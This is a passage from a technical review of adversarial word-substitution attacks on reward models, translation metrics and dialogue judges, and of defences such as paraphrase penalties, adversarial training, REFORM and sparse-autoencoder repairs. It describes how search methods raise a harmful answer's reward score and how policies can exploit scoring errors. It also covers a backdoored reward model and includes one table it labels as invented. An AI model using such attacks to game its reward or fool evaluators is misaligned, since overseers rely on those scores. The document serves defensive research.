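Masked-model swaps needed the fewest steps on all four reward models, even though the gradient method has access to the weights and the masked model doesn't. Gradient-guided swaps were faster on the retriever and the reranker, possibly because reward model scores also depend on how well a text reads, so nonsense tokens hurt an attack on a reward model more than one on a retriever or reranker.

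The averages count each failed attack as 512 steps. Without the failures, the averages in the first row are about 45 steps for masked-model swaps, 73 for gradient-guided swaps and 68 for character and word edits. Masked-model swaps still take the fewest steps, but character and word edits now take fewer than gradient-guided swaps.

The number of steps can also differ from the number of changed words, because the search can edit one position several times. Steps vary in size too, since a masked-model step may replace a whole word while a character edit changes one letter. These attacks also took a lot of computation. At 256 candidate texts per step, 48.6 steps require about 12,000 scorings, compared with roughly 1,000 for a TextFooler attack on a 200-word answer.

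#### Whether the swaps improved the bad answers

Tamber and colleagues describe no constraint on meaning, and an attack that raises a bad answer's score rarely needs one. Their printed example for the reward model may be an exception. The rejected response gives eight steps for building a generator of racial slurs, and the attacker edited it from the sixth step on. After 195 masked-model swaps, the text includes instructions to check that the code produces no slur and to make the generator "almost useless", and it ends with a statement that racist content is illegal. The answer is still bad because the first five steps are unchanged, but its ending is closer to a refusal, so a higher score is partly fair.

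The gradient-guided version of the same response took 371 swaps and the character version took 4,295. The second number is far above the 512-step limit, so the example must come from a longer run. Both versions are mostly nonsense, so a reward model that prefers either to the chosen refusal has plainly made a mistake. The masked model's lead may therefore come partly from real improvements to the response. Tamber and colleagues similarly say that many of the single masked-model swaps that raised a score may have been valid in context, and they think a small rise after such a swap may not matter.

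When an attacker instead tries to lower the score of a good answer, masked-model swaps could again need the fewest edits, but only because reversals such as replacing "safe" with "unsafe" do the most damage to the answer itself.

#### Smaller budgets and untried synonyms

An attacker limited to 20 swaps in a 200-word answer would have far fewer steps than these attacks used. The paper's only test of a smaller budget used character and word edits against the retriever. With 128 steps and 64 candidates per step, the attack succeeded on 72.2% of texts, down from 99.7% at the full budget. That test doesn't show whether masked-model swaps would keep their lead on a reward model when every method has only a few steps.

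Tamber and colleagues list synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors among the attacks they did not try. Other researchers used such synonyms in PRADA, an attack on ranking models.

### The one run of TextFooler on reward models

TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, but its 18.8% success rate in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* isn't directly comparable with the 99.3% that Tamber and colleagues report for masked-model swaps. The TextFooler experiment required a second scorer to disagree with the attacked model, while Tamber and colleagues relied on each pair's existing labels.

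For each prompt, the TextFooler run produced 50 altered versions according to the main text, or 100 according to the appendix, and kept the one that raised the score most. The researchers suggest that TextFooler did badly because it was designed to attack weaker models such as BERT, without preference pairs in mind. Its smaller search could also explain much of the gap, since it tried at most 100 versions, compared with about 12,000 scorings in the other search.

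No one appears to have published a test of PWWS or BERT-Attack on a reward model, so WordNet synonyms, which PWWS uses, have not been tested on these models.

### Word edits that lower translation metrics

Researchers have also attacked other learned scorers to lower the scores of good texts. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, attacked three metrics that compare a translation with a human reference translation. BLEURT and COMET are trained to imitate human ratings, while BERTScore compares word representations and is not trained on ratings. The texts were 19,000 German-to-English translations from the 2012, 2017 and 2022 rounds of a yearly translation competition.

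The study used four attacks from the TextAttack library: CLARE, a genetic search with candidates from counter-fitted vectors, Input Reduction (which deletes words) and DeepWordBug (which changes letters). An edit counted if it lowered the metric by more than one standard deviation and raised the text's perplexity under GPT-2 by no more than 10. The table gives the share of translations for which each attack found such an edit, pooled over the three years.

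| Attack | Kind of edit | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | masked-model words | 99.1% | 99.3% | 20.6% |
| Genetic search | counter-fitted synonyms | 74.4% | 77.1% | 11.9% |
| Input Reduction | deleted words | 40.6% | 32.1% | 51.0% |
| DeepWordBug | changed letters | 9.2% | 9.1% | 13.5% |

Masked-model words did better than counter-fitted synonyms on all three metrics, although deletions did best against COMET. The source of the words may not explain this gap, because CLARE used a beam search and could also insert and merge words, while the synonym attack used a genetic search. The perplexity limit also favours a masked model, which chooses words that fit the sentence. The limit probably rejected many misspelt sentences too, which could explain the low figures that led Huang and Baldwin to conclude that the metrics are insensitive to changed letters.

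Huang and Baldwin deliberately set no limit on how much an edit could change a translation's meaning. A translation metric itself measures similarity of meaning, so if a similarity filter and the metric gave conflicting results for an edit, either could be wrong. Instead, ten fluent English speakers rated how much of the reference's meaning each original and edited translation expressed, which gave 2,800 pairs with at least three ratings each. They saw both versions side by side with the changed words highlighted, which Huang and Baldwin expected to make the raters exaggerate the damage.

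The metrics still penalised the edits more than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and attack. In one example, changing "pot" to "casserole" in "I don't have an oven, just a large pot" lowered COMET's rating by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95. If the two scales are roughly comparable, about 1.5 standard deviations of COMET's drop were error. The raters saw only edits that had already lowered a metric sharply, so the result shows that a search can find errors of this kind, not that the metrics over-penalise ordinary changes.

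Huang and Baldwin also devised a check that needs no raters. They looked for edited translations that had a high BERTScore against the original translation but scored much lower than the original against the reference. Among 4,000 translations, CLARE produced 160 such contradictions, the genetic search 45 and Input Reduction 25. The check can't work directly on a reward model, because a reward model scores a response to a prompt and doesn't measure how similar two responses are.

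#### How far a translation metric resembles a reward model

Like reward models, BLEURT and COMET learn from human judgments and give a text a single number. The main difference is that they compare the text with a reference. The reference for the oven sentence contains the word "pot", so replacing that word in the translation moves it away from the reference, even if the new word is just as good. A reward model scores a response using only the prompt and the response, so there is no reference wording to match.

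The texts are also single sentences, so one swap changes a larger share of the text than it would in a 200-word answer. The human ratings covered only meaning, but people also judge an answer on its tone and usefulness. The results on these metrics are good evidence that learned scorers can overreact to a changed word, but weaker evidence about which source of replacement words would work best on a reward model.

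### Word edits that lower scores for good dialogue replies

Some automatic dialogue judges score a reply by reading only the conversation and the reply, without a reference answer, which makes them closer to reward models. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked ten dialogue scorers with 100 samples from each of four datasets. Seven of the scorers need no reference. Three of these are purpose-built evaluators, and the other four are chat models asked to rate replies.

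An attack on a good reply counted as successful if the attacked scorer rated the edited reply much lower while Google's PaLM 2, which stood in for human judges, still rated it well. The table gives the average success rate over the seven scorers, calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Synonym replacement | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Rewriting by PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 5.0% | 41.1% | 56.0% | 92.9% |
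| DREAM | 9.4% | 34.0% | 31.3% | 87.7% |
| MuTual | 5.4% | 27.1% | 20.6% | 86.3% |
| PersonaChat | 18.0% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 77.0% |

TextFooler was slightly ahead of BERT-Attack on three datasets. BERT-Attack led only on DailyDialog, by a wide margin, but its seven success rates there are 53, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58 and 59, in the order of the table's rows. Seven different scorers would be very unlikely to produce that sequence, which looks like spreadsheet autofill.

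The masked model's clear advantage on translation metrics therefore disappears here, which may be partly because the two studies counted success differently. Huang and Baldwin counted every fluent edit that lowered the score enough, and asked people about the edits separately. Chen and colleagues counted an edit only if a second judge still approved of the reply. A source of substitutions that often succeeds by changing the meaning would do well under the first rule but lose those successes under the second.

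Chen and colleagues argue that word swaps rarely produce replies that are good but score low, because a swap that preserves the sentiment can still make the reply bad. In a conversation about a film, "That's my favorite movie" stops making sense when "dish" replaces "movie".

The high figures for rewriting should be discounted because PaLM 2 both wrote the new replies and judged them. The program showed PaLM 2 the scores of its earlier attempts, which were higher when PaLM 2 rated the text highly and the attacked scorer rated it poorly. The word-swap attacks had no such feedback from the judge. Chen and colleagues also checked the texts by hand, but this does not remove the advantage of searching with the judge's own scores.

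### An experiment that would settle the question

Running all the published attacks on one reward model wouldn't show which kind of substitution needs the fewest edits. Hauser and colleagues point out that TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE differ in search order, constraints and source of candidate words all at once. A fair experiment would vary only the source of candidate words.

#### Models, pairs and sources

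The researcher needs to test several reward models, because results from a single model can be misleading. Tamber and colleagues, for example, found the 3B Skywork model harder to fool than both the 1B and 8B versions. All the models should get the same preference pairs, limited to those that every model ranks correctly before the attack, and the attacker should edit only the chosen response.

Four sources of candidate words would cover the main positions in the debate: WordNet, counter-fitted vectors, a masked language model from a different family than the reward models, and a large language model that suggests substitutes for one word at a time. A fifth run with random words would show how much any change lowers the score. The comparison can't include rewriting whole passages, because that has no clear number of edits.

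Each source of substitutes should supply at most ten candidates per position, since a longer list gives the search more chances to succeed. WordNet will often supply fewer, so the researcher should report the number of scorings along with the results.

#### Search, budget and filters

An attack can rank the words in an answer by how much the reward model's score changes when each one is deleted. Ranking them once for each answer and reward model lets the search visit words in the same order for every source of substitutes. A greedy search then replaces words in that order until the rejected response scores higher than the preferred one.

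A limit of 10% of the words would allow 20 swaps in a 200-word answer. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) used the same limit for attacks on classifiers on every dataset except AG's News, where it allowed 30%.

Filters are harder to keep neutral, because a minimum cosine between counter-fitted vectors favors the source that uses those vectors, and a perplexity limit favors the masked model. The main run should therefore apply only rules that treat all sources alike, such as skipping stop words and never changing the same word twice, and human readers should judge validity. A second run could add each source's usual filters to measure how much they help.

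#### What the raters decide

Raters should compare each edited response with the rejected one without knowing which response the attacker changed or where the substitute words came from. They should be able to rate the two as equally good, as the raters in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* could. A flip is valid if most raters still prefer the edited response and agree, when they see it beside the original, that it keeps the meaning and reads acceptably.

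Huang and Baldwin checked for careless raters by including 15 repeats and 15 versions with four random words missing in every batch of 100 items. They discarded a batch if the rater did not penalise the missing words significantly more than the repeats, and kept 177 of 268 batches.

The main result should be the number of valid flips per 100 pairs attacked, including pairs where the attack failed. Readers can't calculate this from separate success rates and ratings, because the easiest flips may also be the least valid. These invented results show how the ranking could change.

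| Source | Flips per 100 pairs | Share that readers accept | Valid flips per 100 pairs | Average swaps per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked language model | 80 | 15% | 12 | 2 |
| WordNet | 60 | 20% | 12 | 3 |
| Counter-fitted vectors | 45 | 40% | 18 | 4 |

Swaps from the masked model flip the most pairs with the fewest edits, but swaps from the counter-fitted vectors expose the most mistakes. Finding which source needs the fewest edits also requires counting the valid flips each one reaches within one, two, five swaps and so on.

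#### How many pairs it would take

Every source of substitute words attacks the same pairs, so the analysis can compare the sources pair by pair. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that suits this comparison. For each pair, it computes the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the chosen response before and after an alteration, and takes the difference. It then compares the average difference with what chance would produce if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. In a comparison of two sources, the difference would be 1 if only the first source gave a valid flip on that pair, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. *Reward Auditor* also corrects for the false positives that come from running many tests at once, and a comparison of four sources would need the same correction.

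Suppose one source gives a valid flip on 15% of pairs where another fails, and the reverse happens on 5%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 155 pairs. Comparing four sources with each other takes six tests, and the stricter significance threshold needed for each raises the number to about 240 pairs. That makes at most 960 edited responses per reward model, or 4,800 judgments with five raters each, about half of the 10,080 that Huang and Baldwin kept after quality control.

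The computing would take much less effort than the reading. At 2,000 scorings per attack, running 240 pairs with each of four sources would take about 1.9 million scorings per reward model. Tamber and colleagues ran their longest attack, which needed several million scorings, in about a day on one graphics processor.

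## Whether training on altered text makes reward models steadier

Developers can train a reward model on altered answers so that harmless rewording changes its scores less. How much this helps depends partly on how much damage a falsely low score does.

### What a falsely low score costs

The language model that learns from a reward model, called the policy, typically writes several answers to each prompt. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Tamber and colleagues use four answers per prompt. Suppose four answers about a child's medicine are equally good, but three say "safe" and score 3.0, while the fourth says "harmless" and scores 2.2. The average is 2.8, so training makes the fourth answer less likely. Over many prompts, a policy could learn to avoid acceptable wordings.

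People also use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to compare AI systems, and a model that reacts to wording may pick an answer for its phrasing rather than its quality.

The opposing view is that falsely high scores are the greater danger because training pushes a policy toward high-scoring answers. Suppose the fourth answer is bad but scores 6.0. The average is now 3.75, and training makes the bad answer more likely. The policy then writes it more often and gets rewarded for it again. If a good answer gets a falsely low score instead, the policy stops writing it but still has three good ones. Falsely high scores are also the greater danger when someone keeps the highest-scoring of 64 answers, because one on any of the 64 can decide the result, while a falsely low score changes it only if it lands on the answer that would have won.

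This argument is convincing as long as the policy has other good wordings available. It fails when the reward model underrates every good answer to a prompt, such as every polite refusal of a harmful request. Training uses only the score differences within the group, so a good answer scored 1.0 beside a bad one scored 2.0 misleads the policy as much as a good answer scored 3.0 beside a bad one scored 4.0.

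The evidence that low scores harm policies is indirect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* cites Shen and colleagues' finding that inconsistent rewards degrade the policies trained on them, but inconsistent rewards include scores that are too high as well as too low.

### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on responses that people had rated, and asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to paraphrase each response. They then added a penalty to the usual loss:

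loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here s is the human rating, y′ is the paraphrase of y, and α sets the strength of the penalty, which was 10 in the main experiments. (The dataset rates five qualities separately, and the formula shows the simpler case of one rating.)

Suppose people rated a response 3.0. One model gives the original 3.1 and the paraphrase 2.5, for a loss of 0.01 + 10 × 0.36 = 3.61. Another gives both texts 2.7, for a loss of 0.09. The penalty favours the second model, even though it is less accurate on the original. Wu and colleagues also tried adding the paraphrases to the training data with the same rating. Under that loss the two models' losses are much closer, at 0.26 and 0.18, so there is less pressure to give up accuracy for consistency.

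The models were tested on the original and altered pairs in reWordBench. Chat Hard contains conversations in which the two responses differ subtly. The last two columns give the percentage points of accuracy lost when paraphrasing was the only alteration.

| Prompts | Standard, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, altered pairs | Paraphrase loss, standard | Paraphrase loss, with penalty |
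|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% | 4.9 | 5.5 |

On Chat Hard, altering the text lowered accuracy by 16.6 points without the penalty and 8.7 points with it. About half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise on the altered pairs. The loss also shrank on the safety prompts, but the penalised model was less accurate on both the original and the altered pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

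Surprisingly, although the penalty trains the model on paraphrases, it barely changed the loss under paraphrase on Chat Hard and slightly increased it on reasoning. On both sets, most of the gain came from other alterations, which Wu and colleagues present as a sign that the training generalises. Some of the remaining paraphrase loss may be justified, because when two responses differ only subtly, a paraphrase that drops one detail can remove the reason for preferring the better one. The large gain on ordinary chat may be partly because the same Llama model wrote both the training and test paraphrases.

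The penalty also helped when Wu and colleagues used the reward model to choose answers. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the language model on answers chosen this way. The answers chosen with the penalised model beat those chosen with the standard model in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was again Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so it may have favoured answers chosen by a reward model trained on its own paraphrases.

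### The same idea against a search

Tamber and colleagues tried a very similar penalty, the squared difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase, and found much weaker gains. The table shows results for their 3-billion-parameter reward model after each kind of training. The attacks are the same as in the earlier comparison. Each attack result is the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets. The last column is the average accuracy on two benchmarks of ordinary pairs.

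| Training | Masked-model swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Character and word edits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3% (48.6) | 95.3% (93.8) | 93.3% (97.9) | 63.3% |
| Paraphrase penalty | 98.7% (61.3) | 94.0% (118) | 92.7% (128) | 62.7% |
| Changes to token vectors | 98.0% (65.8) | 92.7% (123) | 89.0% (148) | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 97.7% (73.5) | 92.0% (142) | 85.0% (163) | 63.4% |
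| Character and word edits | 96.0% (71.4) | 88.0% (176) | 67.0% (256) | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 97.0% (76.2) | 68.3% (258) | 73.7% (226) | 63.2% |
| Last four methods combined | 97.0% (83.1) | 64.7% (272) | 62.7% (276) | 62.9% |

Masked-model swaps still succeeded 98.7% of the time after paraphrase training. They took about a quarter more steps, but a stronger training penalty did not reliably raise that number. The correlation between training strength and resistance to these swaps was 0.09, compared with 0.72 for training on gradient-guided swaps. Tamber and colleagues therefore left paraphrasing out of their combined method.

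#### Why the two results can both be right

The tests measure different things because reWordBench applies the same edits to every model, while Tamber and colleagues search for the edits that work best against the model they are attacking. Suppose a rejected response trails by 2 points and each step of the search gains 0.05, so the attack needs 40 steps. If training halves every gain, the attack needs 80 steps, which is still far below the limit of 512, so the success rate stays the same. A fixed set of edits can't be extended with more steps, so halving its effect can prevent many flips.

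The two studies also differed in how much accuracy on unaltered pairs they were willing to lose. Tamber and colleagues set the medium strength of each method, the one in the table, to minimise the loss on unaltered pairs, and even their strongest setting had to do better on those pairs than the standard model. Wu and colleagues' penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. A stronger penalty might have slowed the masked-model search more, but with a similar drop in accuracy. The penalty weights, 10 in one study and about 0.001 in the other, are not comparable because the scores are on different scales.

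Paraphrases keep the meaning of a text, so training on them teaches a reward model which changes to ignore. Word swaps by a masked language model may freely change the meaning of a rejected response, and the reward model has to recognise that the new text is still bad. Paraphrase training contains no such examples.

The results are consistent if a paraphrase penalty reduces a model's average reaction to rewording but gives little protection against a persistent search. A word-substitution attack on a good answer has to keep the meaning, as in one test, and searches for the worst case, as in the other. Neither study tested the two conditions together.

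### Training on several kinds of edit at once

The combined training mixes four methods. Three of them alter a response in a single step, with a character or word edit, a gradient-guided swap or an unrelated inserted sentence. The fourth makes small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens, in the direction that most increases the training loss. For the first three, Tamber and colleagues add the penalty

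w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

where y′ is the altered response and w sets the strength.

The combined model was the hardest to fool on all three attacks in the table. Masked-model swaps still succeeded against it 97.0% of the time, though, and the average number of steps rose only from 48.6 to 83.1. Excluding failed attacks, the averages are about 45 and 70. None of the four methods trains on masked-model swaps, so any protection has to carry over from other edits. Stronger training on gradient-guided swaps alone lowered the attack's success rate to 89.7% and raised the average to 140 steps, while losing only half a point of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

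The penalty applies only when an edit raises the score, so a 2-point rise adds a penalty of 4w but a drop of any size adds none. This makes sense for character edits and inserted sentences, which usually make an answer worse. But the training never corrects a model that wrongly lowers a good answer's score after a harmless swap, and it might encourage the model to mark down anything unusual. All the attacks in the study are designed to raise scores, so the results can't show whether this happened. The paraphrase penalty, unlike this one, applies to changes in both directions.

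#### The policies trained with these models

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either the standard or the combined version of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They tried two strengths of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the resulting policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, presenting each pair in both orders.

| Policy trained with combined version, medium strength | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average score (−2 to 2) |
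|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the standard version, weaker drift penalty | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| Against the standard version, stronger drift penalty | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |

The differences are statistically significant but small. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the combined version won about 52% and 54% of comparisons. For scale, the policies trained with the standard reward model averaged +0.29 and +0.21 against the untrained starting model. The policies trained with the combined version also drifted less from the starting model, as expected if they found fewer errors to exploit.

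Tamber and colleagues think robustness helped apart from any gain in ordinary accuracy. The medium-strength combined version was slightly more accurate on ordinary pairs, at 67.8% against 66.9%, so accuracy could also explain its result. But a high-strength version supports their view, because the judge preferred its policies about as often even though its loss on unaltered pairs was slightly worse than the standard model's. The comparison doesn't show whether the policies used a wider range of sound wordings, since the judge only picked the better answer.

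### REFORM's retraining on falsely low scores

REFORM, which generates good answers that the reward model scores low, trains directly on the errors that the one-sided penalty ignores. Pathmanathan and Huang first select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, which are the pairs the model already ranks correctly by the widest margins. This gives roughly 2,100 and 3,750 pairs on their two datasets. Earlier work by Pathmanathan suggested that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns.

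For each pair, they generate a low-scoring version of the preferred answer and a high-scoring version of the rejected one. They keep the first only if it scores below the original rejected answer, and the second only if it scores above the original preferred answer. They then pair each kept version with the original answer it was compared against, leaving the preference label unchanged. They add these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

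Pathmanathan and Huang report that the retrained model was significantly more robust and kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs. They also report that it preserved policy quality under three common ways of using preferences or reward scores, including picking the best of several answers. But their robustness tests use padding, capital letters, repeated phrases and misspellings, mostly applied to harmful words. None replaces words with synonyms, so the results provide little evidence about substitution attacks.

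The selection rule is riskier for low scores than for high ones. A generated "good" answer enters the training data when the reward model scores it too low, even if nobody has confirmed that the answer is good. REFORM's garbled refusal of the shampoo prank would pass if it scored below the rejected response. Retraining would then teach the new model to prefer it, turning a correct low score into a mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang note that people could label the generated answers, which would remove much of this risk at extra cost.

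### Repairing scores with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and reconstructs the activations from them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses one to correct a reward model's scores without retraining the model. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features and, in the main experiments, applied them to the twelfth layer of each reward model.

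The researchers tried two repairs. Whenever the model scores an answer, feature steering almost switches off the 200 features that rise most, on average, when an answer is altered. Residual correction leaves the activations unchanged and adds a learned weighted sum of the features to the score. They train the weights to restore the original ranking of altered pairs by a margin while keeping the correction close to zero on unaltered pairs.

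The table gives results on the held-out 30% of the Anthropic HH pairs that each attack had flipped. "Restored" is the share of flipped pairs that the model ranked correctly again after the repair. "Kept" is the share of unaltered pairs that it still ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Paraphrase, steering: restored / kept | Paraphrase, correction: restored / kept | Appended phrases, correction: restored / kept |
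|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 29.5% / 85.8% | 20.5% / 93.8% | 81.3% / 96.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 44.0% / 76.8% | 33.3% / 93.5% | 95.2% / 93.9% |
| Beaver 7B | 25.5% / 92.3% | 65.3% / 85.2% | 100.0% / 86.8% |
| Poisoned model 7B | 35.4% / 84.8% | 26.6% / 98.1% | 92.0% / 95.6% |

For the Llama-based Skywork model, the repairs restored 20.5% to 29.5% of the pairs flipped by paraphrasing, and up to 81.3% of those flipped by appended warnings and endorsements. Steering also broke 14.2% of the unaltered pairs. If it broke other pairs at the same rate, it would restore more pairs than it broke only if more than about a third of the pairs the model scored were flipped. Steering also lowered the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, from 87.0% to 81.4%, while residual correction left it at 87.1%.

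On TruthfulQA, residual correction restored between 51.7% and 82.1% of the paraphrased pairs, though each test set had fewer than 60 flipped pairs.

#### Why scattered word changes are harder to undo

An appended warning adds the same few phrases to every altered answer, so it activates the same features each time, while a paraphrase changes different words in different answers. If a 200-token answer gains a 15-token warning, and one feature has strength 10 on each warning token, that feature's strength averages about 0.70 over the 215 tokens, as in residual correction. If a paraphrase instead changes 30 words, and each activates a different feature once at strength 10, each feature averages only 0.05. The repair then has to learn many small effects, most of which won't recur in the next answer.

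A control experiment on the poisoned model supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the 200 selected features with 200 chosen at random. For the backdoor trigger, which is a single inserted word, the selected features restored 95.1% of pairs and the random ones restored 14.1%. For paraphrases, they restored 35.4% and 34.8%, so selecting the features made almost no difference.

The features that paraphrasing changes may also carry meaning that the reward model needs. The researchers suggest that these features are more entangled with legitimate content than the features behind appended phrases. For example, suppressing the features that respond to "harmless" in place of "safe" could also weaken the model's response to real statements about safety.

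Detecting an alteration is easier than reversing it, because knowing that a pair has changed doesn't tell the model which response deserves the higher score. The classifier described earlier recognised most flipped paraphrase pairs, but some of its accuracy came from recognising the rewriter's style. When Claude replaced GPT-4o in the attack on the Llama-based Skywork model, without retraining the classifier or the repairs, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, and both repairs restored only 17.8% of the flipped pairs.
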